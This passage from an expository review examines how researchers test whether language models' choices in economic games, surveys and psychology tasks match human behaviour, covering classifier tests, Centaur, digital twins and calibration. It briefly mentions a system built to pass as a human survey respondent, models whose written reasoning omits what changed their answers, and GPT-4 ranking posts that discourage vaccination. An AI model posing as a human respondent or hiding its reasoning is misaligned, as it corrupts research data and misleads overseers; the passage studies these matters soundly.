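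The detector also gave Alg1 a 96% probability of being human in that game, and Alg1 won among the emulators. Pevnitskaya had written both the detector and Alg1, and Arifovic and colleagues acknowledge that an emulator has an advantage if it shares the detector's logic. Alg1 was more regular than people. It earned exactly 12 points per player in the Battle of the Sexes and cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma, which no human group did. A detector that also checked for variation between pairs would have easily identified it as a program.

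*The Implementation of the Turing Tournament* (Arifovic, 2005) reports what the researchers describe as a first trial of the method. They ran the tournament once, although the design calls for repeating it until the winners are clear. They took the learning models' parameters from earlier studies without tuning them, and most of the models were not designed for repeated play with one partner. They planned to continue with more complicated economic settings.

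Language models have since shown a similar difficulty with turn-taking. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 play ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes with a program that alternated between the two options, as people often do. GPT-4 kept choosing its preferred option, so they matched in only half of the rounds. Changing the wording, labels and payoffs made no difference. When asked, GPT-4 could correctly predict the program's next move from the fifth round on, but it kept choosing as before unless the prompt told it to predict before choosing. With that instruction, it coordinated better with human partners, and they more often believed they were playing with a person.

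Slightly newer models varied widely in the same game. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), pairs of Claude 3.5 models coordinated almost perfectly, while pairs of Llama 3.1 405B models remained largely uncoordinated. The study measured whether the two players matched but not whether they took turns, and a pair can match without taking turns, as pairs using fictitious play do.

### Training a classifier

The tournament's designers had to decide what each detector should look for. The informed judge removes that decision but requires both distributions, which cannot be estimated by counting when there are many questions. Eleven yes-or-no questions allow 2,048 combinations of answers, and most would appear once or never in a sample of a few hundred people.

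A classifier is an algorithm that learns to sort examples into groups. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe how to turn one into a statistical test:

1. Label every human example "person" and every model example "model", with equal numbers of each.
2. Shuffle the examples and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train the classifier on the training set.
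4. Measure its accuracy on the test set, which it has not seen.
5. Compare this accuracy with 50%, the accuracy of guessing.

If people and the model choose from the same distribution, a detector's accuracy on n test examples varies around 50% with a standard error of ½/√n. With 200 test examples the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, so an accuracy above about 56% is significant at the 5% level.

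*Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) explains how a classifier relates to the informed judge. An ideal classifier's odds of "person" over "model", multiplied by a known constant, equal the ratio pₖ/qₖ that the judge uses. A real classifier only approximates this ratio, so its true accuracy cannot exceed ½ + ½ TV. If its accuracy is 80%, TV must be at least 0.6, apart from sampling error.

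The method can use many answers at once, and its result is a percentage that is easy to interpret. Researchers can also check which examples the classifier identifies most easily and which questions it relies on most, to learn how the model differs from people as well as whether it does.

The most important weakness is that an accuracy near 50% may only mean that the classifier was too simple or had too little training data. A larger training set leaves fewer examples for testing, which matters when the difference between the model and people is small. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a classifier whose true accuracy is 55% would give a significant result in 41% of studies with 200 test examples and 94% of those with 1,000. For this reason, *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) calls such tests unsuitable for small data sets.

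Accuracy can also mislead when the groups differ in size. With 900 answers from people and 100 from a model, a classifier that labels every answer "person" is 90% accurate. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) notes that standard classifiers minimise the overall error, and suggests moving the cutoff between the two labels.

A classifier can also succeed for uninteresting reasons. Lopez-Paz and Oquab trained classifiers to separate real photographs from computer-generated ones and got near-perfect accuracy however good the generated images looked, because the classifiers detected faint checkerboard patterns that the generating software left in the pixels. When the researchers described each image by features from a network trained on natural photographs, the scores became useful for comparing the image generators. In an economic game, a classifier could similarly tell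 the model from people by a dollar sign, a decimal point or a refusal to answer.

### A detector built from eleven questions

Dgani, Geva and Goldstein (2026), in *Just Be Human*, took care to remove such cues. They put 11 questions from research on cognitive biases to 914 people and 12 language models. One question mentions a random number, 65, and then asks what percentage of African countries are in the United Nations. Another asks how many committees of two a group of ten people can form. Gemini 3.6 Flash at first gave no direct answer to one question in 90% of attempts, so the researchers kept asking until it did. They also tested a system that Westwood had designed to pass as a human survey respondent. For 84 of its 200 simulated people, it answered "I don't know" at least once. No human subject did this, so the researchers removed that option and collected the answers again.

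They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, on all but one of the 13 systems and tested it on the remaining one. Their measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen model respondent as more machine-like than a randomly chosen person. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC averaged 0.993 and was 0.983 for Westwood's system. With only the three most useful questions, it was still 0.993. When the training data contained only nine older models, the AUC on three newer ones, including ChatGPT 6 Astra and Claude 5.0 Opus, was 0.991.

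These results are very strong, especially because the detector had never seen the models it was tested on. Some of the signal may come from questions with an exact answer, such as the number of committees, which is 45. A current model can calculate this, while many people only estimate it. This resembles the "hyper-accuracy" that Aher and colleagues found. But none of the systems had any information about the detector. A program that drew its answers from published human distributions would be much harder to catch, at least for a detector that examined each question separately.

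### What separate tasks miss

A model can match people on each question separately without matching them overall. For example, two populations of 100 people might each play a dictator game and a public goods game. In both populations, half the people give $50 as dictators and the other half give nothing, and half contribute all $20 to the common pot and the other half contribute nothing. But in population A the same people are generous in both games, while in population B generosity in one game is unrelated to generosity in the other.

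| Dictator gift and contribution | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| $50 and $20 | 50 | 25 |
| $50 and $0 | 0 | 25 |
| $0 and $20 | 0 | 25 |
| $0 and $0 | 50 | 25 |

When each game is compared separately, the KS statistic, the Wasserstein distance and TV are all zero, and the win rate equals that of human self-play. But the TV between the joint distributions, which cover both choices by the same person, is 0.5. An informed judge who sees both choices can therefore name the population correctly 75% of the time, by answering "A" if the person was generous in both games or neither, and "B" otherwise.

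In population A, but not in population B, a charity that knew who gave money in the first game could predict who would contribute in the second. The example also shows how much a test can depend on the classifier. A logistic regression that gives each game its own weight would do no better than chance here, because the averages are the same in both populations. If the researcher added a term for whether the two choices match, the regression would reach 75% accuracy.

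A model that answers each task in a separate session with the same prompt is like population B, since nothing connects one answer to the next. Dgani and colleagues built most of their model respondents this way, with a separate call for each question. A detector could use the missing links between answers, but this was probably not the main signal in their study. The classifier caught Westwood's system almost as often, even though that system kept a persona and a memory of its earlier answers.

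Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, tested one such link, between people's politics and how they judge the news. They gave three models the personas of 522 people who had rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. The people rated headlines favouring their own side about 0.5 points higher than those favouring the other side. The gap was 86% as large for GPT-5.2 and 36% as large for the smaller Gemma 2 9B, while Llama 3.2 3B had no such gap. Labels rating the headlines' accuracy also affected Llama far more than people, explaining about 17% of the variance in its ratings (partial η²), compared with 0.3% for people.

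### Sequences of choices

One person's choices over time also have a joint distribution. Suppose every person has a fixed habit in the prisoner's dilemma, so that 45% always cooperate and 55% always defect, while GPT-4 decides afresh in each session. With ten choices by the same player, the informed judge's best accuracy is 79%, compared with 96% when the choices come from ten different people. Ten cooperative choices in a row now point slightly towards a person, and any mixture of choices points to GPT-4.

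When a task involves a sequence of choices, researchers can also vary whose past choices the model sees. They can show it a person's real choices and ask it to predict the next one, or they can let it continue from its own. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain why the two methods can give very different results. In a reversal learning task, a player chooses 100 times between two slot machines. One pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 rounds the odds swap. Suppose a player starts with the better machine, notices the swap after a few rounds, and changes machines once. The rule "repeat the last choice" correctly predicts 98 of this player's last 99 choices. But if the rule continues from its own choices, it never changes machines.

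### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe Centaur, a model built to simulate human choices across many experiments, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, leaving out 10% of the participants in each experiment for testing. Centaur predicted the choices of these held-out participants better than the original Llama did, and better than specialised psychological models in all but one experiment. On average it gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models.

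Binz and colleagues also let Centaur continue from its own choices, which they call a much stronger test. One task was the horizon task, in which players choose between two slot machines and explore more when they have more rounds left. Centaur scored 54.1 on average and people scored 52.8, which counted as equivalent with a margin of 3 points. That margin is generous, because the standard deviation of the human scores was only 2.9. Better evidence comes from another task, which distinguishes players who repeat what paid off from players who plan ahead. Centaur's simulated players included both types and mixtures of them, as human groups do.

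Namazova and colleagues came to a less favourable conclusion. In the reversal task, Centaur predicted the next choice better than Llama but adapted less well when it continued from its own choices. Some of its simulated players never changed machines. In the horizon task, people behave differently when more rounds remain, but Centaur did not, and its choices did not improve over the rounds as much as people's. In a card-sorting task it was not trained on, it made many more errors than people, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one.

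The two studies disagree about the horizon task partly because they measured different things. Binz and colleagues compared total scores and an estimate of how much each player explored, while Namazova and colleagues followed the choices round by round. A simulation can match the totals without matching the sequence of choices. The reversal result is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the benchmark was a simple learning model instead of real people.

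Opinions on Centaur's usefulness still differ. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes data from models like Centaur as often hard to distinguish from human behaviour. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed psychological theories from experiments with 25 participants each, all simulated by Centaur. The researchers then tested the theories on ten experiments with real people, and report that such theories can generalise to humans. A simulation may therefore be good enough to suggest a theory even if a detector could tell it from real people.

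### Matching individual people

A simulation can reproduce a population's joint distribution without predicting what any particular person will do. Some researchers therefore build "digital twins", which are prompts that contain one person's interview or earlier answers. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) describe two large examples in their review, *This human study did not involve human subjects*. The researchers divided each twin's accuracy by the rate at which the person reproduced their own earlier answers. Twins based on interviews with 1,000 people scored 85% on a general social survey, and another set scored 88% on behavioural economics experiments. If people repeat 80% of their own answers, for example, a score of 85% means that the twin gets 68% right.

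Individual accuracy has the same bias towards the most common choice as the random-draw test. Suppose 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B, and nothing in their interviews shows who will choose which. If every twin answers A, 70% of them are right. If the twins instead match the human distribution exactly, only 58% are right. Twins can therefore score high on accuracy while varying much less than the people they represent.

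Centaur's training data contain little information about the participants' age, personality or social background, so the model can adapt to a person only through the choices that person has already made in the experiment. Binz and colleagues plan to add this information so that later versions can capture individual differences.

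## What can passing or failing such a test establish?

Suppose a model's gifts in the dictator game match those of several thousand students so closely that neither a distance nor a trained detector can separate them. It is tempting to conclude that the model makes decisions as people do, but that conclusion rests on five premises:

1. The students represent people in general.
2. The statistic would have revealed any difference that matters.
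3. The model did not recall its answers from published experiments.
4. The match extends to tasks that nobody has tested.
5. Similar choices come from a similar process.

Weaker conclusions need fewer of them.

| Conclusion | Premises needed |
|---|---|
| The model's choices in this game resemble these students' choices | 2 |
| The model can stand in for people in general in this game | 1 and 2 |
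| The model can stand in for people in a new experiment | 1 to 4 |
| The model makes decisions as people do | 1 to 5 |

### Why a failure is easier to interpret

Failing the test shows a real difference between the model, as prompted, and the human sample, provided that both played the same game and the study had enough answers to make chance an unlikely explanation. For example, GPT-4 cooperated in 92% of its prisoner's dilemma sessions and people in 45%, and those rates would still differ even if another statistic matched. Passing shows only that the researcher found no difference with one statistic, and another statistic or a larger sample might still reveal one.

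A failure may also be specific to the prompt. In Bin Tareaf's experiments, swapping the order of two actions moved one model's cooperation rate by 58 points. Failing does not show that the model is unlike every person either, since some individual people would fail too.

### Does the human sample represent people?

Most of the human choices in these comparisons come from MobLab's students, and other samples give different targets. MobLab players cooperated 45% of the time in the first round of the prisoner's dilemma, while Affonso's benchmark for one-shot games is about 37%. With a margin of 10 points, a model that cooperated 30% of the time would match Affonso's benchmark but not the MobLab rate. Hullman and colleagues add that many well-known behavioural results have failed to replicate, and that few studies comparing models with people allow for error in the human data.

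Researchers can fix much of this by collecting more human data or narrowing the claim. For example, a model of American students is useful for studying American students.

Errors that cancel out within the sample are harder to see. Suppose younger players all give $20 and older players all give $40, in equal numbers. A model that reversed the two groups would match the pooled distribution exactly and be wrong about every player. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a Pew Research Center report, found that simulated survey respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. Hullman and colleagues describe a replication by Cui and others of 156 experiments, in which the share of main effects that models reproduced fell from 77% to 42% for socially sensitive topics such as race and gender. Researchers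 therefore need to check the match separately for each group they want to discuss.

### Does the statistic detect the differences that matter?

Every measure leaves out some feature of the choices, so a critic can always name another pattern that nobody has checked. The win rate does not measure spread, a test of averages does not measure the shape of the distribution, and separate tests of each task do not measure how one person's choices are related across tasks.

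However, a researcher only has to rule out differences that affect the intended use, and some distances do this with a mathematical guarantee. Let g(x) be an outcome that depends on the choice x, and suppose that changing the choice by $1 changes the outcome by at most L. Then

|average of g for people − average of g for the model| ≤ L × W₁

Suppose a sponsor adds 50 cents to every dollar that dictators give, so L is 0.5. If the true Wasserstein-1 distance is $4, the average top-up forecast from the model's choices is off by at most $2.

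The guarantee fails when the outcome jumps at a threshold. If the sponsor instead pays a $10 bonus for each gift of at least $50, a model that gives $49 whenever people give $50 has a W₁ of less than $1 but predicts no bonuses for those gifts. Total variation is the right measure here because the predicted average of any outcome between $0 and $10 can be wrong by at most $10 times the total variation distance, which in this case would be large. A close match can therefore support a specific forecast if the researcher chose a distance that suits it.

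### Did the model recall the answers?

Most of the human results were public before current models finished training. If a model reproduces them from its training data, a test on famous games will overstate how well it would do on a game that nobody has written about. Hullman and colleagues call the condition that rules out this problem "no training leakage". Researchers can seldom confirm it for the largest commercial models, because developers typically publish a cutoff date for the training data but not the data. Hullman and colleagues also cite a review of 53 studies comparing people with models, in which only one study tested predictions on new scenarios.

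That one study, since published in *Nature*, is the best evidence against the worry. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) collected 70 survey experiments with 119,330 participants from nationally representative US samples. In such an experiment, randomly chosen groups see different material, such as two versions of a message, and answer the same questions. The treatment effect is the difference between the groups' answers. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate the answers of many kinds of Americans and compared the simulated effects with the 469 real ones.

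The working-paper version, *AI Forecasting* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects. The predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation stayed high for studies not yet published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff, so GPT-4 could not have recalled their results. TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* (2026) describes a similar finding, in which GPT-4 predicted the overall pattern of answers months before anyone gave them.

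This evidence rules out simple recall as the whole explanation, but it supports a weaker conclusion than a match between choice distributions would. A new experiment on vaccine messages resembles many old ones, so GPT-4 may have relied on similar published studies. Correlation also ignores scale. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 4 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 8, the correlation is 1. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out that GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice the size of the real ones. The study covers surveys rather than games played for money. In a second set of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, the correlations were lower, although still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

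### Does the match extend to new tasks?

A model that doesn't rely on recall could still fail when the task changes. Liang contrasts language models with economic theories: a theory's assumptions determine what it predicts in a new situation, whereas nothing forces a language model's choices in a new task to be consistent with its earlier ones. Liang accepts that a model may have learned a general representation of human behaviour that would keep its choices consistent, but wants evidence of this before anyone relies on it.

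Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, looked for such consistency and did not find it. They took 30 short moral scenarios that earlier researchers had used to show that GPT-3.5 judges as people do, and changed a few words in each so that its meaning changed a lot. Each of 374 people rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both.

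| Change to the scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to "shame" him → to "shave" him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free "wrongfully" → "rightfully" convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

Every model's average ratings had a correlation of at least 0.97 with people's on the original scenarios, but between 0.46 and 0.64 on the reworded ones. The rewording moved people's ratings by 2.20 points on average, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B and 1.25 for Centaur, the version of Llama trained on psychology experiments.

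The researchers wrote the rewordings to expose this weakness, so the experiment shows that such failures occur but not how common they are. Some of the new scenarios are also very strange (one involves an elderly mosquito and an elevator), and people's average ratings of them covered a narrower range, which by itself tends to lower a correlation. All four models are old, and current ones may well interpret the changed words correctly. Still, the experiment shows that a near-perfect match on familiar material can be a poor guide to slightly different material, and this would be worth checking in any model.

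Schröder and colleagues also cite a proof by van Rooij and others that no feasible procedure can learn, from observations alone, a model that responds as people do to every possible input. If the proof applies to language models, each of them must respond differently from people to at least one input, though not necessarily in a task that researchers care about.

Training on more human data seems to help with transfer. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), collected 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments and used them to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. In studies outside the training set, its predictions were 36% closer to the human distributions than those of the original model. This improvement is relative, so a distance of 0.25, for example, would fall to 0.16.

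Researchers can also use random sampling to test whether a model's accuracy transfers to other tasks. Hullman and colleagues describe an approach by Manning and Horton that begins with a complete list of the tasks of interest. The list might contain 500 public goods games, with every combination of group size, starting money and multiplier. The researcher picks games from the list at random, collects human choices for them, uses some of the games to choose the best prompt and measures the model's accuracy on the rest. Because the games are a random sample, the researcher can use that accuracy to estimate the model's accuracy over all 500, with a confidence interval, even if the model has memorised some of them. The estimate doesn't apply to games that aren't on the list, such as an auction.

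### Do similar choices come from a similar process?

Two players can make the same choices for different reasons. A dictator may give $50 out of sympathy, out of habit or because half is an easy number to think of. A single choice is not enough to tell which reason applies, though a longer sequence of choices provides more information.

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated rock-paper-scissors. In an earlier experiment, 411 people each played 300 rounds against one of 15 simple bots. Each bot had a pattern that an attentive player could exploit, such as usually playing the move that beats the opponent's last one. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and the smaller GPT OSS 120B play the same bots under closely matched conditions.

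They then used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly writes and revises programs, to search for short programs that predicted each player's next move. For people and for each model, they picked the simplest program that predicted nearly as well as the best one. Each of these programs had two parts. One learned which moves had paid off, and the other tried to predict the opponent. The main difference was in the second part:

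- For people, the program counted how often the opponent had played each move, which takes three numbers.
- For the two Gemini models, it also took account of the previous move, which takes nine.
- For GPT 5.1, it used 27.

The Gemini models and GPT 5.1 also won more often than people and found the bots' patterns sooner. The program for people predicted the models' moves significantly worse than the models' own programs did, and the models' programs were similarly poor at predicting people.

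This is good evidence that people and these models follow different rules in this game, but the programs only describe behaviour, and the researchers do not claim that they are the true mechanisms. The human program describes an average person, so skilled players may track more than three numbers. Sharing one component with the human program is also weak evidence that a model plays as people do. GPT OSS 120B's program also counted the opponent's moves, but the model's win rate fell as the game went on, while people gradually learned to exploit many of the bots.

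Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, proposes a general explanation. A human choice is the solution that standard theory prescribes plus a correction, δ, that arises because people can compute only so much:

human choice = theoretical solution + δ

model choice = theoretical solution

On this account, a model has no δ in famous games because it retrieves the solution from its training data instead of working it out. This fits the finding that models often name lower numbers than people in the two-thirds game. It fits the dictator game badly, because the theoretical solution is to give nothing and GPT-4's gift of $50 is larger than the average human gift. The theoretical solution to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is to defect, but Teo's own table of earlier studies includes a model that cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people. Teo proposes tests that would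 separate the human δ from a model's errors, such as checking whether choices stay stable when the experimenter paraphrases the game, but has not yet run them.

A researcher who only wants to forecast group behaviour does not seem to need a model that decides as people do, as long as somebody has checked the forecasts. Insurers predict how many drivers will crash without reproducing any driver's reflexes, and GPT-4's ranking of messages in the survey experiments is useful however it arises. The process matters for tasks where nobody has checked the forecasts. If a model and people decided in the same way, a change in the task would tend to affect both alike, so a match in one task would be a reason to expect a match in the next. Without a shared process, every new kind of task needs its own check.

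A model's explanation of its choice may not reveal why it made that choice. Hullman and colleagues cite studies in which models' written reasoning left out parts of the prompt that had changed their answers. People also often misreport their own motives, but researchers have decades of experience with the ways they do so.

### Checking a model once, or calibrating it every time

Many researchers compare a model with people in one setting and then use the model alone in a related one. Hullman and colleagues argue that this "validate-then-simulate" approach gives no statistical guarantee, however closely the model matched people in the first setting. Even if the model had never seen the tasks and its errors were small, those errors could be related to the variable the researcher is studying.

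Suppose a researcher wants to know how much more one party's supporters donate than the other's. Let Z be 1 for the first party and 0 for the second, and let ε be the model's answer minus the human answer. When the researcher uses the model's answers in place of people's, the estimated gap is wrong by

bias = Cov(Z, ε) / Var(Z)

If the model's donations are $2 too high for the first party and $2 too low for the second, and the groups are the same size, the average error is zero and W₁ is at most $2. The covariance is 1 and the variance of Z is 0.25, so the bias is $4. A real gap of $3 would look like $7, even though the model would pass any test of the overall distribution with a margin of $5. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and others in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, yet the resulting estimate had a bias of roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals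 contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

Statistical calibration instead uses human answers to correct the model's in the same study. One method, prediction-powered inference, needs a small group of n people whose answers the model has also predicted, and a much larger group of N profiles for which there are only predictions. It estimates the human average as

estimate = Ȳ − λ (f̄ₙ − f̄_N)

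Here Ȳ is the average human answer, f̄ₙ is the average prediction for the same n people, f̄_N is the average prediction for the larger group, and λ is the weight given to the predictions.

Suppose 100 people give $27 on average, and the model predicts an average of $48 for them and $50 for 10,000 other profiles from the same population. The model's predictions are far too high, but this error affects both averages and largely cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The remaining $2 difference suggests that these 100 people are slightly less generous than the population. The estimated population average is therefore 27 − (48 − 50) = $29 with λ = 1, and $28 with λ = 0.5. The same formula can correct a whole distribution, because each point on a CDF is the share of people who gave at most that amount, which is also an average.

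A model that predicted $50 for everybody would leave the estimate at $27, because the two averages would be equal. Yet such a model can do very well in the random-draw Turing test. For calibration, a model is useful only if it can predict which people will give more than others.

Its value depends on the correlation ρ between predicted and actual answers. When simulated answers are plentiful and λ has its best value, n people are worth about

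n / (1 − ρ²)

people without a model. The best correlation that Suchecki and Florès found between a language model's answers and those of the matched person was 0.28, which would make 100 people worth about 109. Doubling the value of the sample would take a correlation of 0.71. Actual gains have been similarly small. In one study that Hullman and colleagues describe, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones was worth at most another 1,275 human decisions.

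Calibration assumes that the people and the additional profiles come from the same population, or that the researcher can reweight them, and that the model was not trained on the study's data. The guarantee holds for large samples and on average over many studies, so the result of a single small study can still be far off.

A common objection is that researchers who have to collect human answers anyway could use those alone. With gains of around 10%, this is often sensible, and Hullman and colleagues raise the same doubt. Calibration makes more sense when human subjects are expensive and a slightly more precise answer is valuable, as in some health research. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) shows when different versions of the method improve precision, and provides software for dividing a budget between recruiting people and generating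 predictions.

Simulations can also help researchers choose which experiments to run on people. Mistakes matter less here because a human study follows, but the simulations must still separate promising ideas from poor ones. In the replication by Cui and others, models reproduced up to 81% of the original main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. Suppose that 20 of 100 possible effects are real. At those rates, the simulations would flag 16 of the real effects and 66 of the others, so only a fifth of the flagged effects would be real, the same share as in a random pick. This calculation is pessimistic because the two rates may come from different models and some of the human studies may have missed real effects. It still suggests that researchers should pay more attention to how a model ranks effects than to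 whether each is significant.

### Should a model choose as people do?

Mei and colleagues found that when GPT-4 differed from people, it was usually more generous and more cooperative. Liang thinks this probably comes from training assistants to be helpful. Whether it is a defect depends on who is affected. The table shows average earnings in one round of the prisoner's dilemma, calculated from the cooperation rates of 92% and 45%.

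| Players | First player earns | Second player earns |
|---|---|---|
| Person and person | $345 | $345 |
| GPT-4 and GPT-4 | $392 | $392 |
| GPT-4 and person | $206 | $531 |

Two copies of GPT-4 playing each other do better than two people. But someone who has GPT-4 play against a person on their behalf earns $139 less than a typical person would, and their opponent earns $186 more. A model that matched the human distribution would remove this disadvantage, but AI agents would then cooperate less with each other.

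A model that copied the human distribution would also be a strange representative for an individual. It would defect for about 55% of its users and cooperate for the rest, whatever each of them wanted. A good representative would follow each user's preferences, so its choices would match the human distribution only if its users were typical and told it what they wanted.

The case for human-like choices is strongest in research simulations, but even there a model does not have to choose like people by default. It can forecast people's choices, as GPT-4 did in the survey experiments, and make different choices itself. Good forecasts could also be misused. Bickley notes that Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. A model that refuses to write such posts might still help someone pick the most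 effective ones from an existing set.
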